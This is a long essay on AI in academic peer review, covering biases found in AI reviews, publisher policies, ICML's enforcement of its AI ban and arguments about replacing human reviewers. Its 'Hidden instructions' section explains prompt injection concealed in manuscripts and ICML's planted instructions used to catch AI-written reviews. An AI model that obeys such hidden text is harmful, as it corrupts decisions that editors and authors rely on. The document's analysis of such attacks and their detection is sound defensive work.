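Authors can benefit from an AI review even if it plays no part in the decision to publish. Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, gave Claude a paper he had already submitted to a leading journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Turner reports that Bloom wished he had consulted it before submitting. In an article in JMIR, a publisher of digital health research, a researcher named Rudolph describes how an AI tool found a gap in a manuscript and suggested additional experiments. Rudolph ran them and thought they improved the paper.

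These stories show that AI advice can be valuable, but people are more likely to tell them when the advice worked. Rudolph adds that such tools sometimes propose extensive experiments that would change the scope of a study. An author who follows every suggestion may spend months on work that no reader needs. The temptation to follow them all is greater when the AI review is official, since an author may be afraid to ignore a comment the editor will also read.

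AAAI's participants rated AI reviews higher than human ones for suggesting improvements to research design and presentation. In written comments, they most often praised the AI reviews' practical advice on revision. These responses don't show whether the advice was worth following. Among authors, 34.4% said the AI review raised important points that the human reviews had missed, and 37.6% disagreed.

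A service such as rapidPeer could directly test how AI and human reviews affect revisions, because its authors have not yet submitted their papers and have time to revise. It could randomly give each author a human review, an AI review or both. Specialists who did not know which type of review each paper had received could then compare the original and revised versions to see whether the authors had fixed serious errors or introduced new ones. The service should also record how long each revision took, since a small improvement may not justify three months of extra experiments.

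## How AI reviews are biased and how they can be manipulated

An AI review may help most authors but still disadvantage some. This problem predates language models. In *AI-assisted peer review*, Checco, Bracciale and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on about 3,300 papers from three computing conferences. The network used only word frequencies, readability and formatting, so it could not judge the research itself. It still predicted 74% of the decisions at a wireless networking conference, compared with about half for guessing.

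The researchers found no useful link between these features and ICLR's decisions, so they had the network predict reviewers' average scores instead. Its typical error was 0.79 points on a ten-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.96 from always guessing the median score.

### Accuracy gained by penalising poor English

Checco and colleagues offer two explanations for the 74%. Careless writing may accompany careless research, or it may make a bad first impression that turns reviewers against sound work. Either way, a network trained on past decisions improves its accuracy by copying the pattern.

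Suppose a journal accepts half of its fluent papers but only 20% of its awkwardly written ones. A program that rejected every awkward paper would match the journal's decisions on 80% of them, even though it rejected all the good ones. If reviewers had rejected some sound papers because of the English, the program's rejections of those papers would be counted as correct.

Authors outside rich English-speaking countries would suffer most, because they more often write in a second language and may not be able to pay for editing. Checco and colleagues add that a program trained on old decisions may miss rising quality in countries that used to publish little. An early version of their network treated certain first names as a good sign. But the researchers did not measure harm to any group of authors, and none of their features counted grammatical errors.

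Current language models seem less sensitive to second-language English than this history suggests. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR papers in four styles: native-speaker, second-language, confident and cautious. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed the versions separately. Their reviews differed little between the native-speaker and second-language versions, and the difference depended on the model. But all the rewritten papers were grammatical, so the test doesn't show how the models treat papers with language errors.

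Confidence had a much stronger and more consistent effect, and the models favoured the confident versions. They may have been penalising heavy hedging more than rewarding confidence, since the cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges, such as "may" or "appears", per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. The cautious versions also did worst on an automated check that the content had stayed the same, so some of the difference in reviews could be a legitimate response to changed content. Still, journals should worry about any reviewer that might penalise authors for admitting uncertainty.

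### Famous authors and institutions

Researchers can test for favouritism by changing only the author's name or university on a paper. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) did this with 252 ICLR papers, nine models, and eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. The table shows how four of the models scored papers that ICLR had rejected.

| Model | Higher score with a highly ranked university | Higher score with a lower-ranked one | Same score |
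|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 26.9% | 7.6% | 65.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 21.9% | 9.7% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.6% | 6.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0% | 0.9% | 95.1% |

The university usually made no difference to the score, but when it did, the better-known one tended to receive the higher score. The researchers also calculated finer scores from the probabilities that seven of the models assigned to each possible rating. This eliminated most ties, and highly ranked universities had the advantage in all seven models. But the finer scores could differ by as little as 0.01 points, so they are better evidence of the bias's direction than of its importance.

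An author's publication record had a larger effect than their university. Listing 100 publications at leading venues instead of none raised the score in roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons, depending on the model. Gender had no consistent effect, as Gemini tended to favour men and GPT-4o mini tended to favour women.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o mini assess ten published papers under 40 invented author names and four real universities. Quality scores were lower for less prestigious universities, by about 1% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. The model's rejection rate as reviewer rose from 6.7% to 7.2%. The average effects of gender and race on quality scores were 0.3% or less, although women at less prestigious universities did somewhat worse than these averages suggest.

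The effect on rejections could be larger for borderline manuscripts, because these ten papers had already passed review at a leading journal. The models in both studies are now old, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

### Generous scores

Many models give almost every paper a good score. In *Gen-Review* (2025), only 35 AI reviews written with neutral instructions scored the paper below ICLR's acceptance line, and the most common score was 8, a clear acceptance. With negative instructions, every review recommended rejection. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports average scores of 7.3 from GPT and 6.1 from Claude, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers.

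AI review scores that barely distinguish good papers from bad ones are harder to correct than scores that are uniformly too high, which an editor could fix by subtracting two or three points from each. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025) found that models gave similar evaluations to good, borderline and weak papers in a collection of 1,683. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that models inflated scores more for weaker papers than for those that people rated highly.

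Newer results are mixed. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested three current models on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The models used a narrower range of scores than human reviewers, and none reproduced the gap between human scores for ordinary accepted papers and for those chosen for talks. The OpenAI and Claude models gave rejected and ordinary accepted papers scores fairly close to those from human reviewers, but they scored the best papers lower than humans did. Overly generous scoring may therefore be a smaller problem in current models than the failure to single out excellent work.

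Estimates of the correlation between AI and human scores also vary widely. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports a correlation of only 0.15, while *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports 0.62 for GPT-5. The second study compared GPT-5's scores with the average human score for each paper, which removes some of the noise in individual reviews. Differences in instructions and papers may also have contributed.

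### The AI review lottery

People who use AI to help write a review also tend to be a little generous. The figures given earlier on AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 come from *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), which ran the detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews and subtracted its average false positive rate on reviews from earlier years. The resulting estimate, that 15.8% of reviews were AI-assisted, is a lower bound because the study did not correct for AI-assisted reviews that the detector missed.

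Next, they compared human and AI-assisted reviews of the same paper, so that differences between papers could not explain the result. Scores in the AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on average. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time.

To estimate the effect on acceptance, they paired each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper on a similar topic that had none. The papers in each pair had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were identical. Comparing these pairs gave the 3.1-point gain in acceptance and the 4.9-point gain for borderline papers.

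The word "lottery" is fair, but which human reviewers an author gets matters far more than whether one of them uses AI. Individual human scores at ICLR typically vary by about 1.7 points, roughly twelve times the average gain from an AI-assisted review. The study also reflects the chatbots of early 2024 and how reviewers used them then.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found that scores in reviews written entirely by AI fell within a very narrow range, and that people using AI were much less lenient than AI alone. A human reviewer seems to correct part of the problem, which is one reason not to apply results about fully AI-written reviews to AI-assisted ones.

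### Weak recognition of novelty

Judging whether an idea is new requires knowledge of other work. In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared reviews by eight models and by human experts on nearly 700 rejected ICLR papers, and sorted every strength and weakness in the reviews by topic. The models' reviews often praised novelty but rarely criticised its absence, while the experts' reviews did both. The models' reviews also focused less on how a paper related to earlier research.

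This weakness appears to have shrunk. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* lists novelty among the concerns that both people and current models often raised. However, the models may not have raised it about the right papers, and participants in AAAI's 2026 pilot still complained about the AI's judgement of novelty.

Some differences in emphasis between AI and human reviews are not clearly faults. Reviews by the current models more often requested comparisons with other methods, while human reviews more often discussed computing costs. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) recommends giving appropriate weight to criticism based on the appendix, but does not advise authors to cut supporting evidence.

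### Preference for AI-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that models chose items described by a language model more often than people did. The evidence is weaker for papers than for consumer products. An earlier version, *AI AI Bias* (2024), asked eight models to choose between two abstracts of the same paper, one by its authors and one by GPT-4. The models chose GPT-4's abstract 52% to 82% of the time. Human judges who had a preference chose it 65% of the time, so GPT-4 may simply have written better abstracts. The researchers called this result inconclusive.

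A model doesn't seem to favour its own text over other models' text. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices from the published experiment and found no such preference, although one of up to about four percentage points could have gone undetected. A journal therefore can't expect to remove the bias toward model-written text by choosing a reviewing model from a different company than the model the author used.

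Whole papers are harder to compare, because an AI-written paper may also contain different research. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave higher scores to AI-written papers than to human-written ones. The researchers showed people the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps. People preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgements and the AI-written paper in 33.3%. This shows that the AI reviewers could be wrong, but not how often, because the pairs were chosen for their extreme scores.

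Sharma and colleagues found that, in real peer review, AI-assisted reviews were more lenient than human reviews towards weak papers, whether human-written or AI-assisted. AI-assisted papers were more often weak, so they gained more from this leniency. AI-assisted reviews scored them 0.63 points higher than human reviews did, compared with 0.25 points higher for human-written papers. Once the researchers accounted for quality, they found no special preference for AI-assisted papers.

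Authors can raise their scores from AI reviewers by changing how a paper is written. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, language models rewrote 60 papers without adding experiments, and AI reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average. Most of the changes were stylistic, but some added interpretations that the results did not support. The rewritten papers contained more hedges as well as more emphatic words, so a more confident tone alone doesn't explain the gain. Human reviewers did not assess the new versions and might also have liked some of the changes.

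Journals can't easily forbid rewriting, because most of them let authors use AI to improve their writing. Editors can reduce the incentive by not using AI scores in decisions.

### Hidden instructions

Some authors have tried to influence AI reviews by hiding instructions in their manuscripts. Human readers do not see this text, but a language model reads it and may follow it. This is possible because the model receives both the journal's request and the manuscript as text, and it can treat instructions in the manuscript as part of the request.

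In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported 14 such papers on arXiv, mostly in computer science, from institutions in eight countries. *Nature* found 18 examples, according to Plagiarism Today's *The Hazards of AI in Peer Review* (2025). These counts do not show how common the practice was, because nobody had checked a random sample of papers.

Sharma and colleagues note that researchers have manipulated AI reviews in this way. Conference organisers have also used the same weakness in real peer review, to detect reviewers who used AI. ICML marked its 2026 papers so that a language model reading one could leave a recognisable trace in the review. The organisers flagged about 1% of reviews as breaking a ban on AI that the reviewers had accepted, and they desk-rejected 497 papers as a result. At least some chatbots that reviewers used in 2026 therefore still responded to text that their users had not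 noticed.

The share of reviews that ICML caught doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed, since many reviewers did not use AI. Results for one model may not hold for another model, or for the same model after an update. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) treats resistance to such attacks as something to measure alongside reviewing ability, and journals should do the same when choosing a system.

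The most useful defence against hidden instructions is to compare the text that software extracts from a manuscript with what appears on the page. A person should inspect any difference, because a faulty PDF or a description added for blind readers can also cause one. The journal can also tell its model to treat everything in the manuscript as material to assess, but the model may not follow this instruction. ICML's rules make hidden instructions grounds for desk rejection, which should deter authors who expect the organisers to check for them.

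### When many journals use the same model

An author whose good paper is rejected can normally try another journal with different reviewers. Suppose each journal has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting the paper. If the journals err independently, the chance that four of them all reject it is less than 1%. If all four follow the same AI model's recommendation, and the model makes the same mistake each time, the chance stays at 30%. Similarly, a bad paper that the model rates highly would pass at every journal that follows it.

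Evidence suggests that AI reviews are more alike than human reviews, although human reviewers don't err independently either, since many share the same training and prejudices. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* measured the similarity of reviews of the same paper on a scale where 1 means identical. Human reviews averaged 0.81 and AI reviews 0.88. Scores from different AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49, so using several models would reduce shared error but not remove it.

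AI reviews of different papers also resembled each other. Claude used one stock question in 21.7% of its reviews, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. But this compares one model with thousands of people, and one person reviewing 60 papers would also repeat favourite questions. The gap was much smaller in real reviews from ICLR 2026, where people used various models and instructions. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if a detector classified them as fully AI-written and 0.467 otherwise.

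*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) reports that ICLR scores also moved closer together between 2023 and 2025. The spread among reviews of the same paper fell by about 10%, but the spread between papers fell by a third, so the scores became less useful for telling papers apart. AI may have contributed, but reviewers also influence one another during discussion, and the mix of papers changed as the conference grew.

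### Which biases are worse than human ones

| Bias | AI reviews | Human reviews | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | Slightly lower scores for less prestigious universities | Hiding names reduced acceptances from top institutions in a randomised trial | Same direction, relative size unknown |
| Gender | Small average effects that vary by model | Mixed results, with no systematic disadvantage for women across 145 journals | Roughly similar |
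| Second-language style | Small effects that vary by model | Several studies found an influence | Relative size unknown |
| Generosity | Average scores of 6.1 and 7.3 | Average score of 4.3 | AI worse, but instructions can reverse it |
| Novelty | Older models rarely criticised its absence | Experts regularly did | AI worse, though the gap has narrowed |
| AI-written abstracts | Chosen 52% to 82% of the time | Chosen 65% of the time | Similar for some models, stronger for others |
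| Uniformity | Similarity of 0.88 | Similarity of 0.81 | AI worse |

Howell and colleagues summarise the evidence on prestige and gender bias in human reviewers. The randomised trial, at a leading economics journal, is good evidence that human reviewers favour famous institutions. But Howell and colleagues did not have people assess the same manuscripts as their model, so they could not say whether the people or the model were more biased. A journal that replaced a strongly biased reviewer with a weakly biased model might treat authors more fairly, even if the model failed a swap test.

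The clearest disadvantage of AI is uniformity, which no journal can fully correct on its own.

### What an editor can check

An editor can run a swap test on past manuscripts by changing only the author's name, university or writing style and comparing the AI reviews. A small test will find only large biases. A journal would need about 40,000 independent reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in rejections from 6.7% to 7.2% that Howell and colleagues found. A test on 100 manuscripts could still expose a system that changed its recommendation for one paper in five.

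The journal should run each version several times, because two single reviews may differ by chance. If the recommendation keeps changing, the editor should not rely on it. Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance but not bias. If a model penalises hedging, the average of fifty of its reviews will be just as biased as one review.

If a model compares two papers directly, it should be given them in both orders. In half of the test runs for which Žatuchin had data on order, the order of the two texts decided at least 40% of the choices.

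Hiding author names takes less work than measuring how much they affect reviews. An editor can remove names, universities, acknowledgements and links from the copy the model reads. But GPT-4o mini still correctly identified who wrote six of Howell and colleagues' ten papers when it had no names or internet access, because earlier versions of the papers or news coverage of them had entered its training data. A system with web search could find a preprint of almost any paper that has one. Howell and colleagues still recommend hiding names rather than telling the model to be fair, because earlier studies found that such instructions produced only superficial or unstable improvements.

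The test set should include papers the journal rejected, because a system that praises everything will look accurate on published ones. If the system's scores barely separate the two groups, the journal can turn off the scores and keep the written criticisms, which an editor can check against the manuscript.

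## Why research has improved peer review instead of replacing it

Most research on software in peer review aims to leave the decision to people, as an editor does by turning off an AI reviewer's scores but keeping its written criticisms. Price and Flach (2017), in *Computational support for academic peer review*, reported that machine learning had begun to automate parts of the process. They emphasised describing reviewers' expertise, matching reviewers with papers and finding new experts. Kousha and Thelwall, reviewing the field after ChatGPT's release, advised against replacing human reviewers. In October 2026, King and Worthington wrote that no scholars had recommended AI as more than a supplement to human review.

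That may be true of research studies, but two essays in The Scholarly Kitchen had already gone further. *Ending Human-Dependent Peer Review* (2023) called human review inequitable and potentially unsustainable, and argued that AI should eventually replace it. *Peer Review Has Lost Its Human Face* (2025) predicted that some pioneering journals might rely entirely on AI review by 2026, which the large publishers' rules still forbid.

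### What older systems could not do

In 2023, software wrote poor reviews, so it made sense to advise journals to use it only as an aid. That reason mostly no longer applies to reports that help authors, since AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts in the Harvard study. It still applies somewhat to decisions about what to publish, because models remain weaker at judging a paper's importance.

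Researchers also prefer problems with answers they can check. A reference either exists or doesn't, and anyone can recompute a p-value. The overall merit of a paper has no such answer. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, one rejected about half of those the other accepted. A team can therefore show that its reference checker has improved, but would struggle to show the same for a program that decides what to publish, even with a better model.

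Researchers have often both trained and tested reviewing systems on human judgements because they lack a better standard. Jiang and Ng, for example, calibrated their Stanford Agentic Reviewer on reviews from ICLR 2025. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, the system's scores agree with a human reviewer's about as well as two human reviewers' scores agree with each other. This similar level of agreement reveals little about how well either the system or human reviewers judge papers.

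Suppose each reviewer's score is the paper's true quality plus a random error, and two reviewers' scores have a correlation of r. A judge who knew every paper's true quality would then have a correlation of only √r with any one reviewer. If r were 0.4, this perfect judge's correlation would be 0.63, and the judge would look quite unreliable. If the reviewers also shared a prejudice, such as a dislike of awkward English, a system that copied it could match their scores more closely than the perfect judge would.

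Recent studies avoid this problem by planting errors in papers or asking specialists to check each criticism. Researchers can now show that an AI's criticisms are better than a person's. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for publishing decisions.

### The rules in late 2026

Most publishers let reviewers use AI to improve a report but not to form the judgement in it, though the specific rules vary a good deal.

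| Publisher, journal or conference | What reviewers may use AI for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | Improving a report's language and searching the literature, with disclosure | No uploading of any part of a manuscript |
| Springer Nature | Lower-risk help, such as improving language or structuring comments | No delegating the review to AI |
| *Journal of Finance* | Drafting or editing a report and looking up references | The reviewer must check the facts and answer for the report |
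| ICML 2026, permissive policy | Understanding the paper and related work, and polishing the review | No asking for strengths, weaknesses, questions for authors or a draft |
| ICML 2026, conservative policy | Nothing beyond ordinary web searches and spelling or grammar checkers | No language models |

A finance professor could use AI to draft a referee report for the *Journal of Finance*, but would break the rules by uploading a page of a manuscript from the *Journal of Financial Economics*, which Elsevier publishes. For 2026, ICLR instead required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and take responsibility for its output.

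Springer Nature announced an updated AI policy on 10 September 2026 in a press release, *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance*. Under the policy, the company considers how someone used AI, how much risk this created and whether a person kept proper oversight. Uses that could influence an evaluation need more oversight and openness than help with language does. The assistant that Springer Nature is developing with Google DeepMind seems to fall into this category, since it will point reviewers to passages that may need closer attention.

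Ethics bodies take a similar position. According to slides from EIFL, an organisation that works with libraries, the Directory of Open Access Journals advises reviewers not to write their reports with generative AI. It advises journals to disclose the tools they use, validate them and have people check the results. EIFL describes this advice as consistent with the positions of COPE, STM and the World Association of Medical Editors. Medical journals are more likely than AI conferences to ban reviewers from using AI, which *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* attributes to stronger concerns about confidentiality.

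University presses made a joint commitment in November, the University Press Charter. Lord (2026), in *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing*, reports that seven presses led by Cambridge and Bristol founded the charter and that 108 publishers from 26 countries had signed it. Signatories promise to put quality above volume, keep human judgement at the centre of AI and support fair recognition for work such as peer review. Albanese (2026), in *Facing Uncertainty, University Press 'Charter' Calls for a Commitment to Scholarly Publishing*, traces the charter to discussions in Britain and North America over the summer. The promises are broad enough that a press could probably sign and still commission AI reviews, provided people made the decisions.

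### How ICML enforced its ban

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025, then introduced two policies for 2026, a ban and a more permissive policy. Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers, according to Dudík. Those who did also had to be willing to review without AI, according to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*. Of the reviewers, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive policy and the rest accepted either.

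The organisers used the hidden instructions mentioned earlier to check compliance. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF to a model and pasted its answer into a report would usually paste the phrases too. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

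The organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that this method would wrongly flag even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban, and a person checked every flag. An AI-text detector with a 0.03% false positive rate, which Pangram achieved on the cancer journals' old reviewer comments, would have wrongly flagged about 16 of those reviews.

The check caught 795 reviews by 506 people. ICML deleted those reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because they had broken the ban in more than half of their reviews. Reviewing was a condition of submitting papers for 398 of the 506, and ICML rejected the 497 submissions that depended on them. The rejections are a strong deterrent, but they also punished co-authors who may have known nothing about the reviews.

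The method will probably catch fewer people in future. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can easily get around it once they know about it, and that it may catch only the most careless use. Some reviewers surveyed by Dudík already considered it obsolete.

### What reviewers do anyway

In an anonymous survey after ICML's reviewing ended, 50.5% of 1,311 reviewers said they had used a language model. More than a fifth of the reviewers whose policy banned language models admitted breaking the ban. Among those under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one use it prohibited. The most common was asking for feedback, questions or edge cases (24.2%), followed by drafting an outline or part of the review (16.2%) and identifying strengths or weaknesses (14.8%).

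Only about 7% of ICML's reviewers answered, and the organisers excluded anyone they had caught breaking the ban, so the true rates could be quite different. In a sample of reviews, Pangram classified just 48% of those by reviewers whom ICML had randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35% of those under the permissive policy. Some of the other reviews under the ban may have come from reviewers who used a grammar checker, which the ban allowed.

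The ban therefore reduced AI use by only about 13 percentage points, which limits what the trial can show about AI itself. When reviewers under different policies read the same paper, the data are compatible with an average difference in scores of up to about 0.07 points either way, on a six-point scale. If the policy affected scores only through AI use, and Pangram measured that use correctly, the largest plausible effect of using AI is about half a point (0.07 divided by 0.13). The trial is good evidence that banning AI made little difference to scores, but much weaker evidence that using it makes little difference.

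Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or doubtful uses often blamed their workload or said they were unsure which uses were allowed. Their uncertainty is understandable, because about 41% of those under the permissive policy had asked a model to check a paper's technical correctness, which the policy neither clearly allowed nor clearly banned. The area chairs, who oversee reviewers and recommend decisions, received no specific guidance, and 46.9% of those who answered had used a language model.

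Journal reviewers use AI too. Blake (2026), in *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act*, cites a 2025 study that classified about 12% of reviews at *Nature Communications* as AI-generated. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article on AI in journal reviewing, calls hidden use "shadow AI" and notes that it is hard for a journal's leaders to observe or measure. A journal that bans AI but cannot enforce the ban may therefore still receive AI-written reviews, without a label to alert the editor to check them.

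### Confidentiality, responsibility and control

Confidentiality is a good reason to stop reviewers from pasting unpublished manuscripts into a public chatbot, but not to reject AI reviews altogether, because a journal can use a model under a contract that forbids the provider to keep the text or train on it. ICML's permissive policy let reviewers upload papers to services that did not train on them and kept them only for a limited time. Confidentiality is even less of a concern when authors have already posted their paper as a preprint.

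A more lasting concern is that someone must answer for the decision. Among the ICML reviewers who had used a language model, 82.6% said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews, but about one in six did not say so. However, this concern mainly supports keeping a human editor. Journal reviewers are usually anonymous and only give advice, so the editor already answers for decisions based on other people's reports. Turner accepts that AI reviews can help authors improve their papers, but thinks an accountable person must decide whether a sound paper is important enough to publish. To take real responsibility, that person would need enough time and expertise to check the AI's main criticisms.

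Another explanation is that publishers own the submission systems and buy tools that fit into them, so editors may have little freedom to change the process. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, describes three recent requests to review papers that seemed substantially AI-written and did not adequately disclose it. All the editors declined to act, and some blamed constraints imposed by their publisher. This is one reviewer's experience, and Munger judged the papers to be AI-written by reading them.

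Publishers' control over peer review can't fully explain why it hasn't been replaced, because conferences run their own reviewing and have also kept human reviewers. AAAI was short of experienced reviewers and could produce an AI review for less than a dollar, yet it kept at least two human reviews for every paper.

AAAI's restraint fits better with the idea that researchers want their peers to judge their work. In *Peer Review 2027*, a group of editors in political science, sociology and communication research call peer review "irreplaceably human" and argue that people should become more involved as AI takes over other parts of research. In a survey by Lemberger and colleagues, researchers who compared AI reviews with human ones overwhelmingly preferred using AI to check their own work before submission to using it to replace reviewers.

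Few people at ICML objected to all uses of AI. In Dudík's survey, 53.9% supported a trial of clearly labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, though most of them wanted authors to be able to choose. Another 29.9% opposed it and 16.1% were unsure. Among reviewers who had not used AI and explained why, only 11.8% said that reviewing should remain a human activity whatever AI can do, while 21.5% distrusted its abilities, so some of the resistance could fade as people see better AI reviews. But respondents were much more willing to let a model explain a paper than assess its originality or significance, so they may accept AI reports long before AI decisions.

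### The case for going further

Human review is slow, and a shortage of reviewers can make it much slower. *Fighting Fire with Fire* argues that a journal near its capacity must either accept longer delays or lower its standards. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue,

average delay = 1 ÷ (capacity − submissions)

If a journal can handle 100 papers a month, its average delay would double if monthly submissions rose from 80 to 90, and double again if they reached 95. If AI screening removed 15 of those 95 papers before review, the delay would fall by three-quarters.

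According to ScienceBlog, Howard Bauchner, a former editor of *JAMA*, has proposed a similar approach, in which an initial AI review would help editors decide which papers to send to reviewers. This could save a lot of unpaid work, but a good paper that the AI undervalues might never reach a human specialist who could defend it. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a summary of the article from UC Davis Graduate School of Management, the researchers say authors should have a right to respond and human reviewers should remain responsible for final judgements. They also want journals to run pilots that measure how AI treats novel or risky work, where an early rejection could do the most harm.

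King and Worthington suggest a larger change, in which a journal could publish an official AI prompt and require authors to submit the resulting review with their paper, along with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. In Turner's description, the editor could read these alongside a second AI review, written from a secret prompt, and call in human reviewers only for hard cases.

This resembles the self-checking that researchers in Lemberger's survey preferred, and the people who know the work best do the first round of checking. But an author could run the official prompt ten times and submit the most favorable review. The journal could prevent this by generating the final review itself, probably at little cost, judging by AAAI's figures.

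Some venues have already given AI a larger role. Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required papers to have AI systems as their main authors. Three AI reviewers assessed the papers before human experts judged the leading ones. The AI reviewers' average scores were 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2 on a six-point scale, so the choice of model could have determined a paper's outcome. The highest and lowest scores for a paper were 2.4 points apart on average. Much of this gap may come from some models being stricter than others, which organisers can correct. The conference was useful as an experiment, but it doesn't show how well AI would choose among papers by human researchers.

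A journal could also publish first and review afterwards. F1000Research publishes articles after basic checks, then posts reviewers' reports beside them. Adding an AI review to such a system would not breach confidentiality, and a mistake in it would not stop anyone from reading the paper. Readers could compare the AI review with the human ones as they arrived. However, people may rely on a faulty medical paper before anyone finds the fault.

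### The case against

Reviewing teaches researchers to read critically and write better papers. More than a third of the ICML survey's respondents did not yet have a PhD, and Dudík urges conferences to preserve what people learn from reviewing. So far, there is little evidence that AI help reduces this learning. Among reviewers who used a language model, 38.2% felt more engaged and 9.1% felt less. But feeling engaged doesn't prove that they learned, and people who no longer review can't learn from it. Losing this training would eventually hurt journals too, because editors need the same skills to recognise when an AI review is wrong.

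Authors may also start writing for the model. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) warns that when useful advice, such as planning an analysis in advance, becomes a universal requirement, authors neglect better theory and exploratory work because these earn no credit. If the prompt were public, authors could see the requirements and revise until the model found no more problems. A secret second prompt would make this harder, though authors might gradually learn what it rewards. In *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research* (2026), Nesseler fears that AI-assisted review will lead to conventional work. Human reviewers follow fashions too, but an unusual paper has a better chance when its reviewers don't all follow the same ones.

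The risk of shared errors is greatest when AI reviews replace independent human ones. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* suggests that journals that share an AI assessment with their reviewers give it to only one of them, so that the editor still gets an independent human opinion. This precaution is simple, but it works only if the journal keeps at least one reviewer who has not seen the AI's assessment.

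Authors might also see decisions as less legitimate if AI replaced reviewers. Erz considers language models excellent at reviewing papers but still sides with those who want peer review to remain human. An author who has spent three years on a study may reasonably want someone in the field to read it before a journal rejects it. But the present system is losing legitimacy too. Nesseler thinks it unacceptable for authors to wait half a year for reports that their own AI could have written in seconds. Authors have even more reason to complain if a reviewer secretly used a chatbot to generate the report.

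After the results of 2026, the remaining objections to AI in peer review are mostly about letting it decide which papers to publish. Poor quality no longer justifies keeping AI from writing reports for authors, and a suitable contract can deal with much of the confidentiality problem. But nobody has shown that an AI system chooses the right papers, and researchers still want a person to answer for the choice. A journal could therefore justify replacing some human reports with AI reviews well before it could justify replacing its editors, provided it kept enough human reviewers to catch the errors that AI reviews have in common.
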